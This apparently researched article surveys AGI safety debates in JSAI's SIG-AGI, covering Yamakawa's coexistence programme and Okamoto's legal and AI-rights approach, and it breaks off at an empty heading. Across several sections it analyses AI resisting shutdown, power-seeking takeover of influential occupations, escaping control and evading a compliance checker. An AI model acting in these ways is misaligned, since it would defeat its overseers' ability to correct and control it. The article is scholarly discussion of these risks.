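# AGI safety and alignment at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's special interest group on AGI (SIG-AGI)

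## What SIG-AGI is and how alignment ideas reached its meetings

The special interest group on artificial general intelligence (SIG-AGI, 汎用人工知能研究会) is part of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's learned society for AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with a broad, human-like range of uses and a strong ability to generalise. JSAI recognised the group in 2015. Its stated purpose is to promote AGI research, but speakers at its meetings have also talked a good deal about what AGI might do to people and about alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values.

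Three positions have emerged at the group's meetings. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the group's chair, expects AI to outgrow human control and looks for ways for humans to live with it. Yoshinori Okamoto, who works at a law and patent firm, wants to align AI through legal institutions, including rights for the AI itself. Naoto Iwahashi of Okayama Prefectural University thinks humans should design an AI's motivations rather than let it form its own. The vocabulary of this debate comes mostly from English-language writing and reached the group by several routes over about a decade.

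### The group, its officers and its papers

JSAI had 6,085 members in March 2026 and runs about 30 study groups, which it sorts into three types. SIG-AGI is type 2. The clearest practical difference is that authors who submit to a type 1 group hand their copyright to JSAI, while those who submit to type 2 and type 3 groups keep it. JSAI's 2017 copyright rules for study-group papers (*一般社団法人人工知能学会の研究会への投稿論文等に関する著作権規程*) set these terms. Only four groups are type 1, on subjects such as knowledge-based systems and spoken dialogue.

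SIG-AGI publishes its papers as JSAI technical reports, which are free on J-STAGE, Japan's online platform for scholarly journals. Some entries are one-page abstracts of talks, and one issue from 2024 opens with a 220-page treatise on learning English, so a place in the series is weak evidence of a paper's quality. JSAI's *第2回汎用人工知能研究会* (2016), the contents page for the second meeting, lists two papers, while JSAI's *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024) lists eleven.

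The group meets about three times a year. In the year to March 2026, it met in August, December and March, with audiences of 34, 177 and 34 (JSAI, 2026). The December audience was larger partly because the meeting belonged to a joint event of 18 study groups that drew 1,372 people. The March meeting, on the 19th, was the group's 32nd. A 33rd would normally have followed in the summer of 2026, but no programme for it could be found.

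Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics did most of the work of founding the group, according to Dentsu-ho, a magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. Yamakawa was prompted to do so by a trip to Oxford in 2012 for AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on AGI. Safety was already on the agenda there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute hosted AGI-12 alongside a second conference on the impacts of AGI, and most of the roughly 150 participants attended both.

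The Japanese group held its founding symposium in Tokyo on 30 September 2015, with a keynote by Ben Goertzel, president of the AGI Society. In the invitation, SIG-AGI (2015) wrote that AGI research was gaining pace in Europe and America and that deep learning had made a goal that once looked out of reach worth investing in. The group did not mention safety in that statement of purpose or in the versions it attached to its programmes in 2021 and 2026.

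Yamakawa chaired SIG-AGI in both 2025 and 2026, judging by the group's officer lists and the CV of Rafal Rzepka, a language-processing researcher at Hokkaido University. The programmes for February 2021 (SIG-AGI, 2021) and March 2026 (SIG-AGI, 2026) both list Yamakawa as 主査 (chair). The next-ranking officer, the 主幹事 (chief secretary), was Ichise in 2021 and Rzepka in 2026. Rzepka's CV lists him as secretary from 2014, when the group was still unofficial, and as chief secretary ("Lead Manager" in the English version) from 2024, but never as chair. An English-language report on a panel of 1 August 2025 (SIG-AGI, 2025) calls him "SIG-AGI Chairperson", which is most likely a loose translation of 主幹事.

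### The concepts

*Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) gives two competing definitions of "alignment". The British government's science department defines it as fitting an AI's goals and behaviour to its developer's values and intentions. The researcher Tan Zhi Xuan describes it in terms of systems that robustly act "in our collective interests", a standard that a company could fail to meet even if its AI satisfied the first definition.

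Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. Two theses that Bostrom made well known connect superintelligence to existential risk. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI's intelligence is no reason to expect it to be kind. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek survival, resources and knowledge as means to those goals. At the 2025 panel, Yamakawa explained this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to keep itself running to deliver the coffee. Together, the two theses imply that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, if its goal leaves people out and it has enough power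 to gather what the goal requires.

How bad that would be depends partly on how many such AIs there are. Yamakawa pointed out at the panel that Bostrom examined the singleton future, in which one agent holds final power over the world, at length without calling it inevitable. He added that the outcome under a singleton would depend almost entirely on whether it is benevolent. Koichi Takahashi, a member of SIG-AGI's expert committee, considers a multipolar future more likely, in which several agents hold each other in check.

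### 2015: risk as a social question

The abstracts of three papers on AGI and society from the group's first meeting express concern about society's readiness for AGI but mention none of these concepts.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design* (2015), Seiichiro Sakurai argued that machines would inevitably win a race against people and that human employment would disappear. Sakurai wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together in response. Arisa Ema's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2015) was less certain about the outcome and more concerned with procedure. Because AGI could change how people live and how they judge what is valuable, Ema wanted many kinds of people involved "from upstream", while the research was still taking shape. Ema also wanted risk management and communication about risk to begin before any crisis, a recommendation that applies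 whether the crisis concerns jobs or a machine that nobody can switch off.

The most worked-out argument came from the economist Tomohiro Inoue. Inoue (2015), in *第二の大分岐* ("The Second Great Divergence"), took a title that alludes to the first divergence, when industrialising economies pulled away from the rest of the world. In a standard growth model, output depends on capital and labour, and each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are only so many workers to run it. Now suppose that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. The shortage of workers stops mattering, and output becomes simply proportional to capital:

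Y = AK

Here Y is output, K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. If the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital to wear each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ without slowing down. Technical progress raises A, so growth keeps speeding up. Employment and labour's share of income fall towards zero, leaving almost all income to the owners of capital. Inoue proposed a basic income for people who own no capital.

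The word "perfectly" matters because if even a few necessary jobs still need a person, the supply of people continues to limit output, and those who do the jobs may earn more than before. Ten years later, Inoue filled this gap by specifying which machines would replace people. In an abstract in JSAI's *The 29th SIG-AGI* (March 2025), AGI replaces office workers and general-purpose robots replace manual workers, with mass unemployment as a possible result. In this scenario, automated research speeds up technical progress and growth rises exponentially. Inoue still included basic income among the remedies, but now also wanted measures to support demand and national funds for developing AGI in Japan.

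Inoue defended that last proposal in December 2025. The abstract, in JSAI's *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025), lists three things that could hold back explosive growth: scarce resources, weak demand and reliance on imported AGI. Inoue anticipated the objection that Japan could buy AGI from abroad instead of making a huge public investment in a foundation model with little chance of winning. Inoue replied that countries that depend on imported AGI may stagnate or decline, so Japan must have its own "sovereign AGI." A possible reason comes from the 2015 model. If almost all income goes to the owners of capital, it matters a great deal which country they live in. But the reply doesn't address the other part of the objection, that a Japanese model would have little chance of winning.

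### 2016 to early 2023

The day before SIG-AGI's founding symposium in 2015, the brain-inspired AI researcher Yuuji Ichisugi warned at an event in Tokyo run by the magazine *WIRED* that an AI smarter than humans might run out of control and disable every safety measure. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (Dentsu-ho, 2015) reported the talk. Ichisugi later presented at SIG-AGI, but on other subjects.

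The group's second meeting, in March 2016, had one paper on a simulated cerebellum for controlling robots and one on telling general programs from collections of special cases. In *汎用人工知能研究者の皆様を支援する為に* ("To support AGI researchers"), 石見, 門岡 and colleagues (2017) proposed speeding up AGI with a blockchain platform for funding research and a project to build the cartoon robot Doraemon. The paper's subtitle, about a new society living in symbiosis (共生) with AGI, can mislead because Yamakawa later used the English word for a programme on surviving superintelligence.

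The 17th meeting, in February 2021, included a talk specifically about risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, gave a one-hour talk titled "Risk analysis and artificial general intelligence", followed by half an hour of questions with Hiroshi Nakagawa and Satoshi Kurihara. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Baum argued that their methods remain useful when neither number is available, and that these methods can inform both the technical design of AGI and the policies around it. He described AGI as a possible severe risk, but also as something that could help against many other risks if people build it responsibly.

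English-language safety groups knew of Yamakawa by then. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, interviewed Yamakawa for *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and asked how AGI could benefit the whole world and not only whoever builds it first.

Rzepka, one of the group's officers, came to alignment through machine ethics. From 2012 to 2014, a government grant paid for Rzepka's work on an algorithm that would judge the morality of human behaviour by mining the web, on the theory that the recorded experience of many ordinary people is a usable source of moral sense. Rzepka began this research before the English term "value alignment" caught on, and by 2017 was giving talks on it under that heading.

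These cases are too few to show how often safety came up in the 22 meetings between the first and the 24th, but Baum's talk shows that the subject came up before ChatGPT was released.

### The growth from 2023

Outside SIG-AGI, the Japan Alignment Conference met in March 2023, and the same year Takahashi and others founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a nonprofit that aims to build a community of safety researchers in Japan. (One of Takahashi's slides dates the founding to September 2024, three months after the talk, which must be a slip.) Takahashi explained the reasons in an abstract for OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), an event in Yokohama. Japan had discussed AI governance since 2014, but the discussion was mostly about immediate risks. Long-term risks had attracted little attention, and few Japanese researchers worked on them.

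ALIGN overlaps heavily with SIG-AGI. Takahashi chairs ALIGN, and its directors in 2024 included Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi, who have both presented papers at SIG-AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety in the United States, was an external adviser. By mid-2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace. It ran study groups on interpretability and governance, held a contest with JSAI for scenarios about superintelligence, and was about to start what it described as the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Takahashi, Russell and Yoshua Bengio were all on the programme of the Yokohama forum. Kurihara, by then JSAI's president, spoke there about the difficulty of aligning swarms of AIs. Ema helped lead the discussion of AI and societal values, nine years after asking SIG-AGI to involve more people early.

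Some speakers at SIG-AGI brought in English-language texts directly. In August 2023 Hirotaka Osawa took up *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks and two colleagues had published that June. The paper sorts the dangers into four kinds: malicious use, a race between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI that escapes control. Osawa had earlier compiled data on science fiction works that feature AI, and he used them to examine how the stories depict each of the four. In the abstract, published in JSAI's *The 24th SIG-AGI* (2023), he sensibly warns that novelists write to entertain the readers of their own day, so nobody should take a danger in a story for a forecast. A large set of stories can show how people imagine AI, so the study bears on public perception but not on the likelihood of the four risks. The risk of a race is also in tension with Inoue's economics,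 since a Japanese sovereign AGI would add another competitor.

A year later, Shota Arimichi discussed "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. JSAI's *The 27th SIG-AGI* (2024) carries a one-page summary. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, and Arimichi set out to explain the reasoning behind such estimates and examine how feasible they were. The summary calls the prediction "notably optimistic", using "optimistic" to mean early, which someone worried about losing control of AGI would not do.

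Takahashi also expanded the imported concept. The Yokohama slides divide alignment research by whether it concerns today's AI or future AI, and by whether it concerns a single model or society as a whole. Most of the familiar techniques apply to single models, including training on human feedback, tests by simulated attackers and inspection of a network's inner workings. For society, Takahashi listed governance, the design of institutions and the study of many agents interacting, with the goal of a "harmonious society" of humans, AIs and AGIs. This included much of what Sakurai and Ema had asked for in 2015, now under the name of alignment. It also makes success harder to define, because there is no test for harmony comparable to testing whether a model follows instructions.

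In December 2025, Misaki Inoue also linked the two concerns, but started from instrumental convergence rather than the job market. She hypothesized that an AI seeking power might take over influential occupations such as teaching or algorithm design, where it would look legitimate, instead of seizing resources openly. Her hypothesis treats the loss of jobs to AI as a means of control, whereas Tomohiro Inoue treats it as an economic problem.

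### Words and numbers

Some alignment terms have no settled Japanese translation. Japanese writers mostly spell "alignment" phonetically, as アラインメント or アライメント, so readers who don't know the English word can't tell what it means. For "existential risk", Yamakawa (2024), in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), used 存在論的リスク. This literally means "ontological risk", after the philosophical study of being, so Yamakawa had to add that the survival of humanity was at stake. The pseudonymous writer bioshok3 (2024), in *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景* ("Serious risks from AI and their historical background"), used 存亡リスク, from a word for survival or ruin. This term is better because it needs no explanation.

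The fourth danger in the *Overview*, "rogue AI", has also been rendered inexactly. Osawa's abstract has "runaway AI", which suggests a machine that can't be stopped more than an agent with its own aims. bioshok3 wrote 不正なAI, roughly "improper AI", and kept the English in brackets.

Safety is now a regular but minority subject at SIG-AGI. Judging by abstracts and titles, alignment, AI rights or danger from AI was the main subject of two of the seven papers in August 2023, two of six in August 2024, three of seven in March 2025, four of ten in December 2025 and two of seven in March 2026.

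One of the two in March 2026 was an invited talk by Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that language models can be aligned too much as well as too little, because a model that mirrors prevailing opinion too closely may spread that opinion's errors. JSAI's award for a SIG-AGI paper that year went to a paper on a different topic, a model that generates language and action together. The safety papers also come from a small group of people. Yamakawa presented at four of the five meetings in that count, and Okamoto presented at all five.

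## Yamakawa's case for coexistence with uncontrollable superintelligence

Yamakawa starts from instrumental convergence, which suggests that a very capable AI will probably resist shutdown. Humans may be able to control it for a while, but the gap in ability keeps growing, and halting development everywhere would be hard. Human survival may eventually depend on the AI's goals and its attitude toward people. Research that could improve either is worth doing now, while humans still have influence. In this form, the argument requires only a serious chance that control will fail and some chance that preparation will help, and it doesn't assume that superintelligence will be friendly.

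### How long an AI would need people

A superintelligence running on computers that it can't repair would still need people. Yamakawa first tried to estimate how long this dependence might last in an abstract that JSAI published in August 2023. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) describes a longer version of the study. Yamakawa asked ChatGPT which technologies AI and robots would need to persist without human help, then reworked its answers into a list of 21. Some are physical, such as self-repair, running semiconductor factories and self-replication. Others include reinforcement learning and the ability to construct an ethics.

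Yamakawa then had language models rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years at most) to 5 (possibly more than a century) in four situations: humans help on the spot, humans help remotely, AIs work alone on Earth, and AIs work alone in space. Three of the five runs used versions of ChatGPT and two used Google's Gemini. In four runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help decreased. Even with full help, the process might take several decades, and AIs alone in space would probably need over a century. In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order for all 21 technologies and rated space as the easiest situation, at about 2.5 for most of them.

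Gemini had given opposite answers to nearly the same question. Yamakawa treated the odd run as a possible insight and listed reasons why space might be easier, such as plentiful solar power and the absence of human regulation. A simpler explanation is that Gemini read the scale backwards. The century figure is also less informative than it sounds, because "over a century" is just the label for the top of the scale. The ratings show what the models' training text describes as hard, which is some evidence about the obstacles but very little about dates.

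In the 2023 abstract, Yamakawa called the assessment provisional, partly because ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. In the longer version, Yamakawa warned against trusting such predictions too much, but added that the logic behind human forecasts is often no clearer.

The study's main contribution to the case for coexistence is its argument that people have bargaining power as long as AI needs human labor, which holds regardless of the dates. Humanity could try to keep that power by deliberately slowing the technologies that would let AI sustain itself, but Yamakawa expected that an AI aiming to survive would resist, and the attempt could turn it into an opponent.

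### Why a superintelligence might care about people

Once people lost their leverage over the AI, they would need its goodwill. In an abstract that JSAI published in March 2024, Yamakawa looked for reasons why a superintelligence might have "universal altruism" despite the orthogonality thesis. Universal altruism is a concern for all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to the AI. A superintelligence may become altruistic to secure its survival within a society. It may also arrive at altruism through autonomous exploration, in which it examines possible values for itself. Yamakawa concluded that altruism was a "realistic and promising prospect".

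Both routes have a gap. Cooperation helps an agent survive when others can return favours or punish betrayal, and humans may eventually be able to do neither. A society of superintelligences could be kind to its own members but indifferent to humans. The second route, exploration, needs a further premise, because the orthogonality thesis allows for an altruistic AI but gives no reason to expect one. That premise could be, for instance, that there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover and then act on.

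Yamakawa also proposed a way for humans to take part in the process. In the 2024 essay on human-brain-like AI, Yamakawa criticised alignment research for treating superintelligence as a tool and suggested "mutual alignment" (相互アライメント), in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other while recognising each other's sovereignty and dignity. An AGI modelled on the human brain would mediate between them. Researchers could match its computations to activity in the nervous system to interpret states such as pain and empathy. It could explain human thinking to other AIs, report their debates back to people, and argue in their society for keeping humans alive. Yamakawa planned to publish design information early so that developers could convert the first AGIs to this form. But even if people could interpret the mediator's states, they couldn't tell from those states whether it had correctly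 understood a much stranger mind.

### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS) was an attempt to turn these ideas into a research field. It is the study of how people could survive, and keep their present values as far as possible, in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence. Its aim is more human-centred than that of Yamakawa and Matsuo's earlier *Life revolution scenario* (2023), which proposed handing control of technology to a society of digital life so that life itself would endure.

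Yamakawa posted a long English version, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, in June 2024. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) presented the idea to SIG-AGI that August in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*. The June abstract gives the aim as the survival and welfare of humankind, and the August abstract adds the well-being of AI, which Okamoto had already written about for the group.

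PSS has three research areas:

- *Analysis* covers a superintelligence's motives and behaviour. One task is to estimate when humans would stop being useful to it.
- *Guidance* covers ways to influence it, including simulations of how altruism might develop among many interacting agents.
- *Human enhancement* covers how people adapt, from finding purpose without work to decentralising society so that one failure does less damage.

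One proposal in the guidance area fits poorly with the others. To make superintelligence robust against attack, Yamakawa suggested that humanity might develop weapons against it, such as a global switch for electromagnetic pulses, or deceive it into believing that various kill switches exist. Yamakawa added that such measures could destroy trust between the two sides. The deception would also have to fool an agent much more intelligent than the people attempting it, and that agent might have read the proposal.

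### The Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis and NAIA

By March 2025, Yamakawa had named the hope behind PSS the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis". *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. Yamakawa adopted it as a premise because human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible. If the hypothesis holds, people's actions can change the outcome, so their efforts are worthwhile even though success is only probable.

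Yamakawa proposed four strategies, with control as one part of the plan. AIs should develop cooperative ethics for themselves. Humans should combine alignment with several layers of monitoring and control. Governments should keep society stable through diplomacy and security measures. A new organisation, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA), should act as a global liaison between humans and AIs and use tools for assessing risk.

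In the longer version, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* (2025), Yamakawa wrote that AIs would have to find NAIA more trustworthy than any other human organisation. It isn't clear how a new body could earn that trust while also helping to monitor the AIs. Yamakawa also postponed the problem of dealing with many AIs that form alliances or fight each other.

In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence public statement that symbiosis among diverse intelligences is humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. Early signatories included the American AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase. One online reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control, since otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic.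 Another replied that the manifesto didn't promise equality and that some symbiosis might survive even if control failed. The reply is reasonable as a fallback plan, though the announcement advocated "equal coexistence with AI". The objection also applies to NAIA, because an AI that keeps agreements with weaker parties when it could break them is already aligned in an important respect.

### Emergent Machine Ethics

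Emergent Machine Ethics (EME) is an attempt to turn the first of NAIA's strategies into a science. Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues (2025) presented it to SIG-AGI in *Toward Emergent Machine Ethics*, at an August 2025 meeting that also held a panel on the subject. Yamakawa and Endo (2025), with Rzepka and Ichise, posted a longer English version, *Emergent Machine Ethics*, on 4 December. They define EME as the study of how ethics emerges from interactions among AIs, humans and hybrids of the two. They hope these intelligences will together form norms that favour symbiosis, which they call "co-creative ethics".

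The programme has three research questions. Under what conditions do such norms emerge and last? How can AIs and humans judge each other's conduct without a central authority? And how can people give AI society good starting values, and later learn from it in turn? For the first question, the authors borrow a concept from evolutionary game theory. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if a few agents that switch to another strategy T can't gain a foothold. Writing E(T,S) for the payoff to T when it meets S, the simplest sufficient condition is:

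E(S,S) > E(T,S) for every alternative T

A small example with invented payoffs shows what this would take. Suppose each AI gets a payoff of 10 from dealing with other cooperative AIs, and looking after humans reduces that by 2. If every AI looks after humans, each gets 8. An AI that cooperates with its peers but neglects humans gets 10, so neglect spreads. If the other AIs penalise neglect by 3, the neglectful AI gets only 7, and care for humans becomes stable. Besides cooperating with each other, then, AIs need a reason to enforce decent treatment of humans. The system of mutual judgement could supply the penalty, but enforcement also lowers the enforcers' payoffs, and someone would have to explain why AIs would accept that.

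Yamakawa and Endo objected to relying on control for three reasons. Human supervisors can't keep up, because methods such as training on human feedback stop working once people can't judge the output. Values that developers fix in advance go out of date as human values change. And groups of advanced AIs produce collective behaviour that is very hard to manage.

The first objection is the most serious, though it assumes that supervisors won't get enough reliable help from other AIs. The objection about outdated values applies only to an AI whose values nobody can revise, and an AI with its own ethics might be harder to update. The last objection is as much a problem for EME as for control, since collective behaviour that is too complex to manage will also be hard to steer towards kindness. The authors answer that humans need only lay the foundations and let the process develop. That demands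 less of later supervisors but much more of the people who choose the starting values, who may not get a second try. The authors hope for convergence but don't guarantee it, and they describe EME as a theoretical framework that still needs large-scale tests.

EME reached an international audience on 27 January 2026, at a machine ethics workshop in Singapore during the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues reported in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that the workshop received 23 submissions and reviewers accepted 11. Yamakawa, Rzepka and Ichise were among the organisers, so the event is better evidence that SIG-AGI members found partners abroad than that outsiders had adopted EME independently.

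The partners came largely from formal methods, the field that specifies ethical rules and checks mathematically that a system follows them. Yamakawa and Endo had listed formal methods under the control approach in the December paper. In Singapore the organisers presented the two as complementary, according to their *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026). Mizuki Oka of the Artificial Life Institute gave an invited talk criticising alignment that imposes fixed ethics from one side. Elizaveta Tennant of University College London and Google DeepMind argued that learning alone isn't enough, because an AI may copy moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake. Tennant proposed combining learning with formal constraints. In the closing discussion, participants considered whether ordinary users should be able to specify an agent's values, and whether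 people and language models both invent reasons for their judgements after making them.

In the workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), Misaki Inoue used Aristotle's types of government to compare rule by one AI, by a few, and by an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs, people and companies. Yamakawa had outlined the ecosystem idea in a 2017 interview. Inoue preferred it because the AIs would have a selfish reason to keep the network stable. That incentive protects people only while the AIs depend on them, and the self-sustaining technologies in Yamakawa's 2023 study would end that dependence.

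### The Boomerang Paradox

In December 2025 Yamakawa went further and argued that attempts to control AI can make it harder to control. In the abstract published by JSAI, Yamakawa calls this the Boomerang Paradox of AI Control and attributes it to four structural dilemmas. Yamakawa's earlier work includes examples of how this might happen. Keeping AI dependent may provoke resistance, and bluffing about kill switches may destroy trust.

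Yamakawa's policy recommendations were to give relationship building a weight of 50% and technical control 30%, and to act within a limited "golden intervention window". This would gain time for approaches such as EME, since Yamakawa doesn't expect control to last. The difficulty of control would start to rise disproportionately once the ratio of AI to human capability passed a critical value between 2.0 and 2.5.

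That threshold rests on three to five historical cases, and Yamakawa calls all the numbers provisional. That is too few cases to support a threshold. Even the simplest graph with a bend has four adjustable numbers: a starting level, a slope before the bend, a slope after it, and the position of the bend. Such a graph could be made to fit three to five cases almost whatever the truth was. The ratio also needs a common unit for human and AI capability, and no accepted one exists. The qualitative warning doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is plausible for some measures, such as deception. It is less plausible for others, such as testing a model before release, which needn't provoke anything.

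### Would effort otherwise be futile?

The claim that human efforts would be futile without benevolent convergence can be a reason to act as if convergence is possible, but it is not evidence that it is. A worked example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0, and let q be the probability that benevolent convergence is possible at all. If it is possible, the chance of a good future is 30% without preparation and 50% with it. If it isn't, the chance is zero either way. Preparation reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Building superintelligence is then worth 30q without preparation and 50q − 1 with it, so preparing is better whenever q is above 0.05. Yamakawa's conclusion therefore holds in this example even if benevolent convergence is very unlikely to be possible. But q is an assumption, and the calculation gives no reason to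 raise it.

Another option is to try to delay superintelligence or avoid building it. Suppose the attempt has no downside of its own, has a 40% chance of working, and leads to a future worth 60 if it works. If it fails, the values are the same as before.

| Choice | Expected value | If q = 0 | If q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build without preparing | 30q | 0 | 6 |
| Build after preparing | 50q − 1 | −1 | 9 |
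| Try to delay, without preparing | 24 + 18q | 24 | 27.6 |
| Try to delay, and prepare | 23 + 30q | 23 | 29 |

Trying to delay is worth 24 even when benevolence is impossible. The claim about futility therefore holds only if superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does and no method of control will work. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. Yampolskiy (2022) argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people can't fully control advanced AI. If that is right, it is at least as good a reason not to build advanced AI as to prepare for living with it.

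Yamakawa has a good reply to part of this. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa accepted that PSS might go unused, because humanity might "boldly decide to halt" development or discover a way to control superintelligence. Given fast progress and the difficulty of the alternatives, Yamakawa still considered PSS "prudent preparation" and a "last bastion" for survival. When q is 0.2, the best choice in the table is to attempt a delay and prepare as well, which supports PSS, but as insurance alongside work on delay and control. By December 2025, Yamakawa and Endo were calling continued control of superintelligence "infeasible", a much stronger claim than the case for PSS requires.

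Another reply is that a world without superintelligence is dangerous too. Yamakawa regards nuclear war and bioterrorism as products of humanity's tendency to conflict, and wants a friendly superintelligence to manage the most destructive technologies. In the example, this danger would lower the value of a successful delay. If that value fell from 60 to 20, building after preparing would beat preparing while trying to delay only if q were above 0.4. This reply therefore needs considerable confidence that AI can become benevolent, whereas the case for preparation needed only a small chance. The simulations that PSS and EME propose could provide some evidence on whether it can, but in December 2025 Yamakawa and Endo listed large-scale tests as future work.

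## Okamoto's case for alignment through law and AI rights

In the 2024 essay on human-brain-like AI, Yamakawa argued that people should recognise a superintelligence as a holder of rights. Yoshinori Okamoto, of the law division at the firm Yuasa and Hara, has been working out since 2023 what such rights could be and how law could align AI in the meantime. Okamoto's earlier papers, from 2017 on, were about intellectual property and the data that AI learns from, and many of the later proposals involve copyright, licensing or certification.

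### Why alignment would need law

Natural science is neutral about values, so no experiment can show which values an AI should follow. In the undated preprint *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, Okamoto concludes from this that engineers can't complete alignment alone. They have to get the norms from elsewhere, and law is one possible source.

Okamoto defines alignment as fitting AI to people's intended goals and to social norms. If alignment meant only doing what someone intended, an AI that broke the law at a user's request would count as aligned. Adding "ethics" instead of "social norms" wouldn't be enough, because many acts are illegal without seeming wrong to anyone, which is why companies have compliance departments.

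Laws also take effect on known dates, unlike changes in ethical standards. As a child, Okamoto once asked someone in a hospital waiting room to stop smoking, and Okamoto's parents apologised to the smoker. The hospital had put out ashtrays, so by the standards of the time Okamoto was in the wrong. Smoking in a hospital has since become unethical, but nobody can say when, whereas anyone can look up when Japan's laws on passive smoking took effect.

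The first step of this argument is sound. But law doesn't settle questions of value either, since it differs between countries and can be unjust. A commenter raised this objection to *Learning Societal Values from Law as Part of an AGI*, an English-language post with a similar proposal. Okamoto accepts that alignment based on ethics is important too, and that ethics can guide the interpretation of law. The preprint's more modest claim is that Japanese legal scholars should treat alignment as part of their subject. Some American legal scholars now do. The *Villanova Law Review* published Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* in June 2026.

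### Three rights to stop

Okamoto regards alignment as human-centred and thinks that people will also need to give AIs rights to live alongside AIs smarter than themselves. *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial General Intelligence* (Okamoto, 2023), presented in August 2023, starts from a simple machine called Type I AGI, which has a model of the world, a problem-solving engine and an evaluation function. In a cleaning robot, the model would represent the rooms and the robot, the evaluation function would score a clean floor above a dirty one, and the engine would search for actions that raise the score.

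The paper's Alignment Incomplete Hypothesis is about Type I AGI. The name suggests that nobody can align such a machine completely, though Okamoto doesn't spell this out in the abstract. One reason to believe this is that designers write or train the evaluation function in advance, but the machine will use it to score situations they never thought of.

Okamoto proposed three basic rights, which correspond closely to the machine's three parts:

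- *To stay in a state where subject and object are not distinguished.* The robot's world model could run without marking any object in it as "me".
- *To stop evaluation.* The robot could switch off its scoring, so that no state of the world counted as better or worse than another.
- *To stop problem solving.* The robot could halt its search for plans and leave the floor dirty.

Okamoto added a "Volatile Evaluation Function", meant to prevent a link between the subject and evaluation. "Volatile" is probably meant in the computing sense, describing memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If so, the robot would evaluate floors during a job but keep no lasting sense that things were going well or badly for itself.

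None of these is a right to go on existing, so they conflict with shutdown less than a human-style right to life would. A machine that is switched off has stopped evaluating and solving problems. Conflict is more likely to come from rights that people add later. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) points out that an AI that is a subject might be entitled to personal rights, and might also bring a drastic loss of human control.

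The design could make an AI only somewhat safer. Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even without a sense of self. An evaluation function that expires after each job would help more, because the robot would then have no reason to plan beyond the job.

It is also unclear what would make the AI use its right to stop. Suppose finishing a job scores 10. If stopping scores less than 10, the AI will always choose to finish, and if stopping scores more, it will stop at once. Designers could have a separate component make the decision, but then the AI has something closer to an off switch than a right. Okamoto's abstract offers no answer to this problem.

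### An AI with its own compliance department

In *Alignment and Human Rights (AI Rights) of Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2023, Okamoto (2023) proposed two designs that would build a legal check into the AI. A carmaker's lawyers can check a new car before it goes on sale, but the makers of an image generator can't do this because even they don't know what it will produce. Okamoto explained the two designs again in the preprint.

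In the "Compliance Architecture", a second AI judges whether each output or action is legal before it happens. For an image generator, this second AI would compare each new picture with those in the training data and release it only if there was no possibility of "similarity" as copyright law defines it. In the "Super Clean Architecture", the generator learns only from data without copyright problems.

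A cautious checker would block a lot of lawful work. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 pictures infringe copyright, and the checker blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would let through about one infringing picture for every 2,000 pictures checked, but it would block about five lawful pictures for each infringing one it caught. Training on clean data avoids this problem but prevents fewer kinds of unlawful acts, since the model could still defame someone or help with a fraud.

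The commenter on the English-language post also objected that an AI can know what people want and not care. Okamoto's checker partly addresses this, because it can block an illegal act whatever the main system cares about. But it works only if the main system can't fool or bypass it, and a superintelligence might be able to.

### The Optimization Prohibition Theorem

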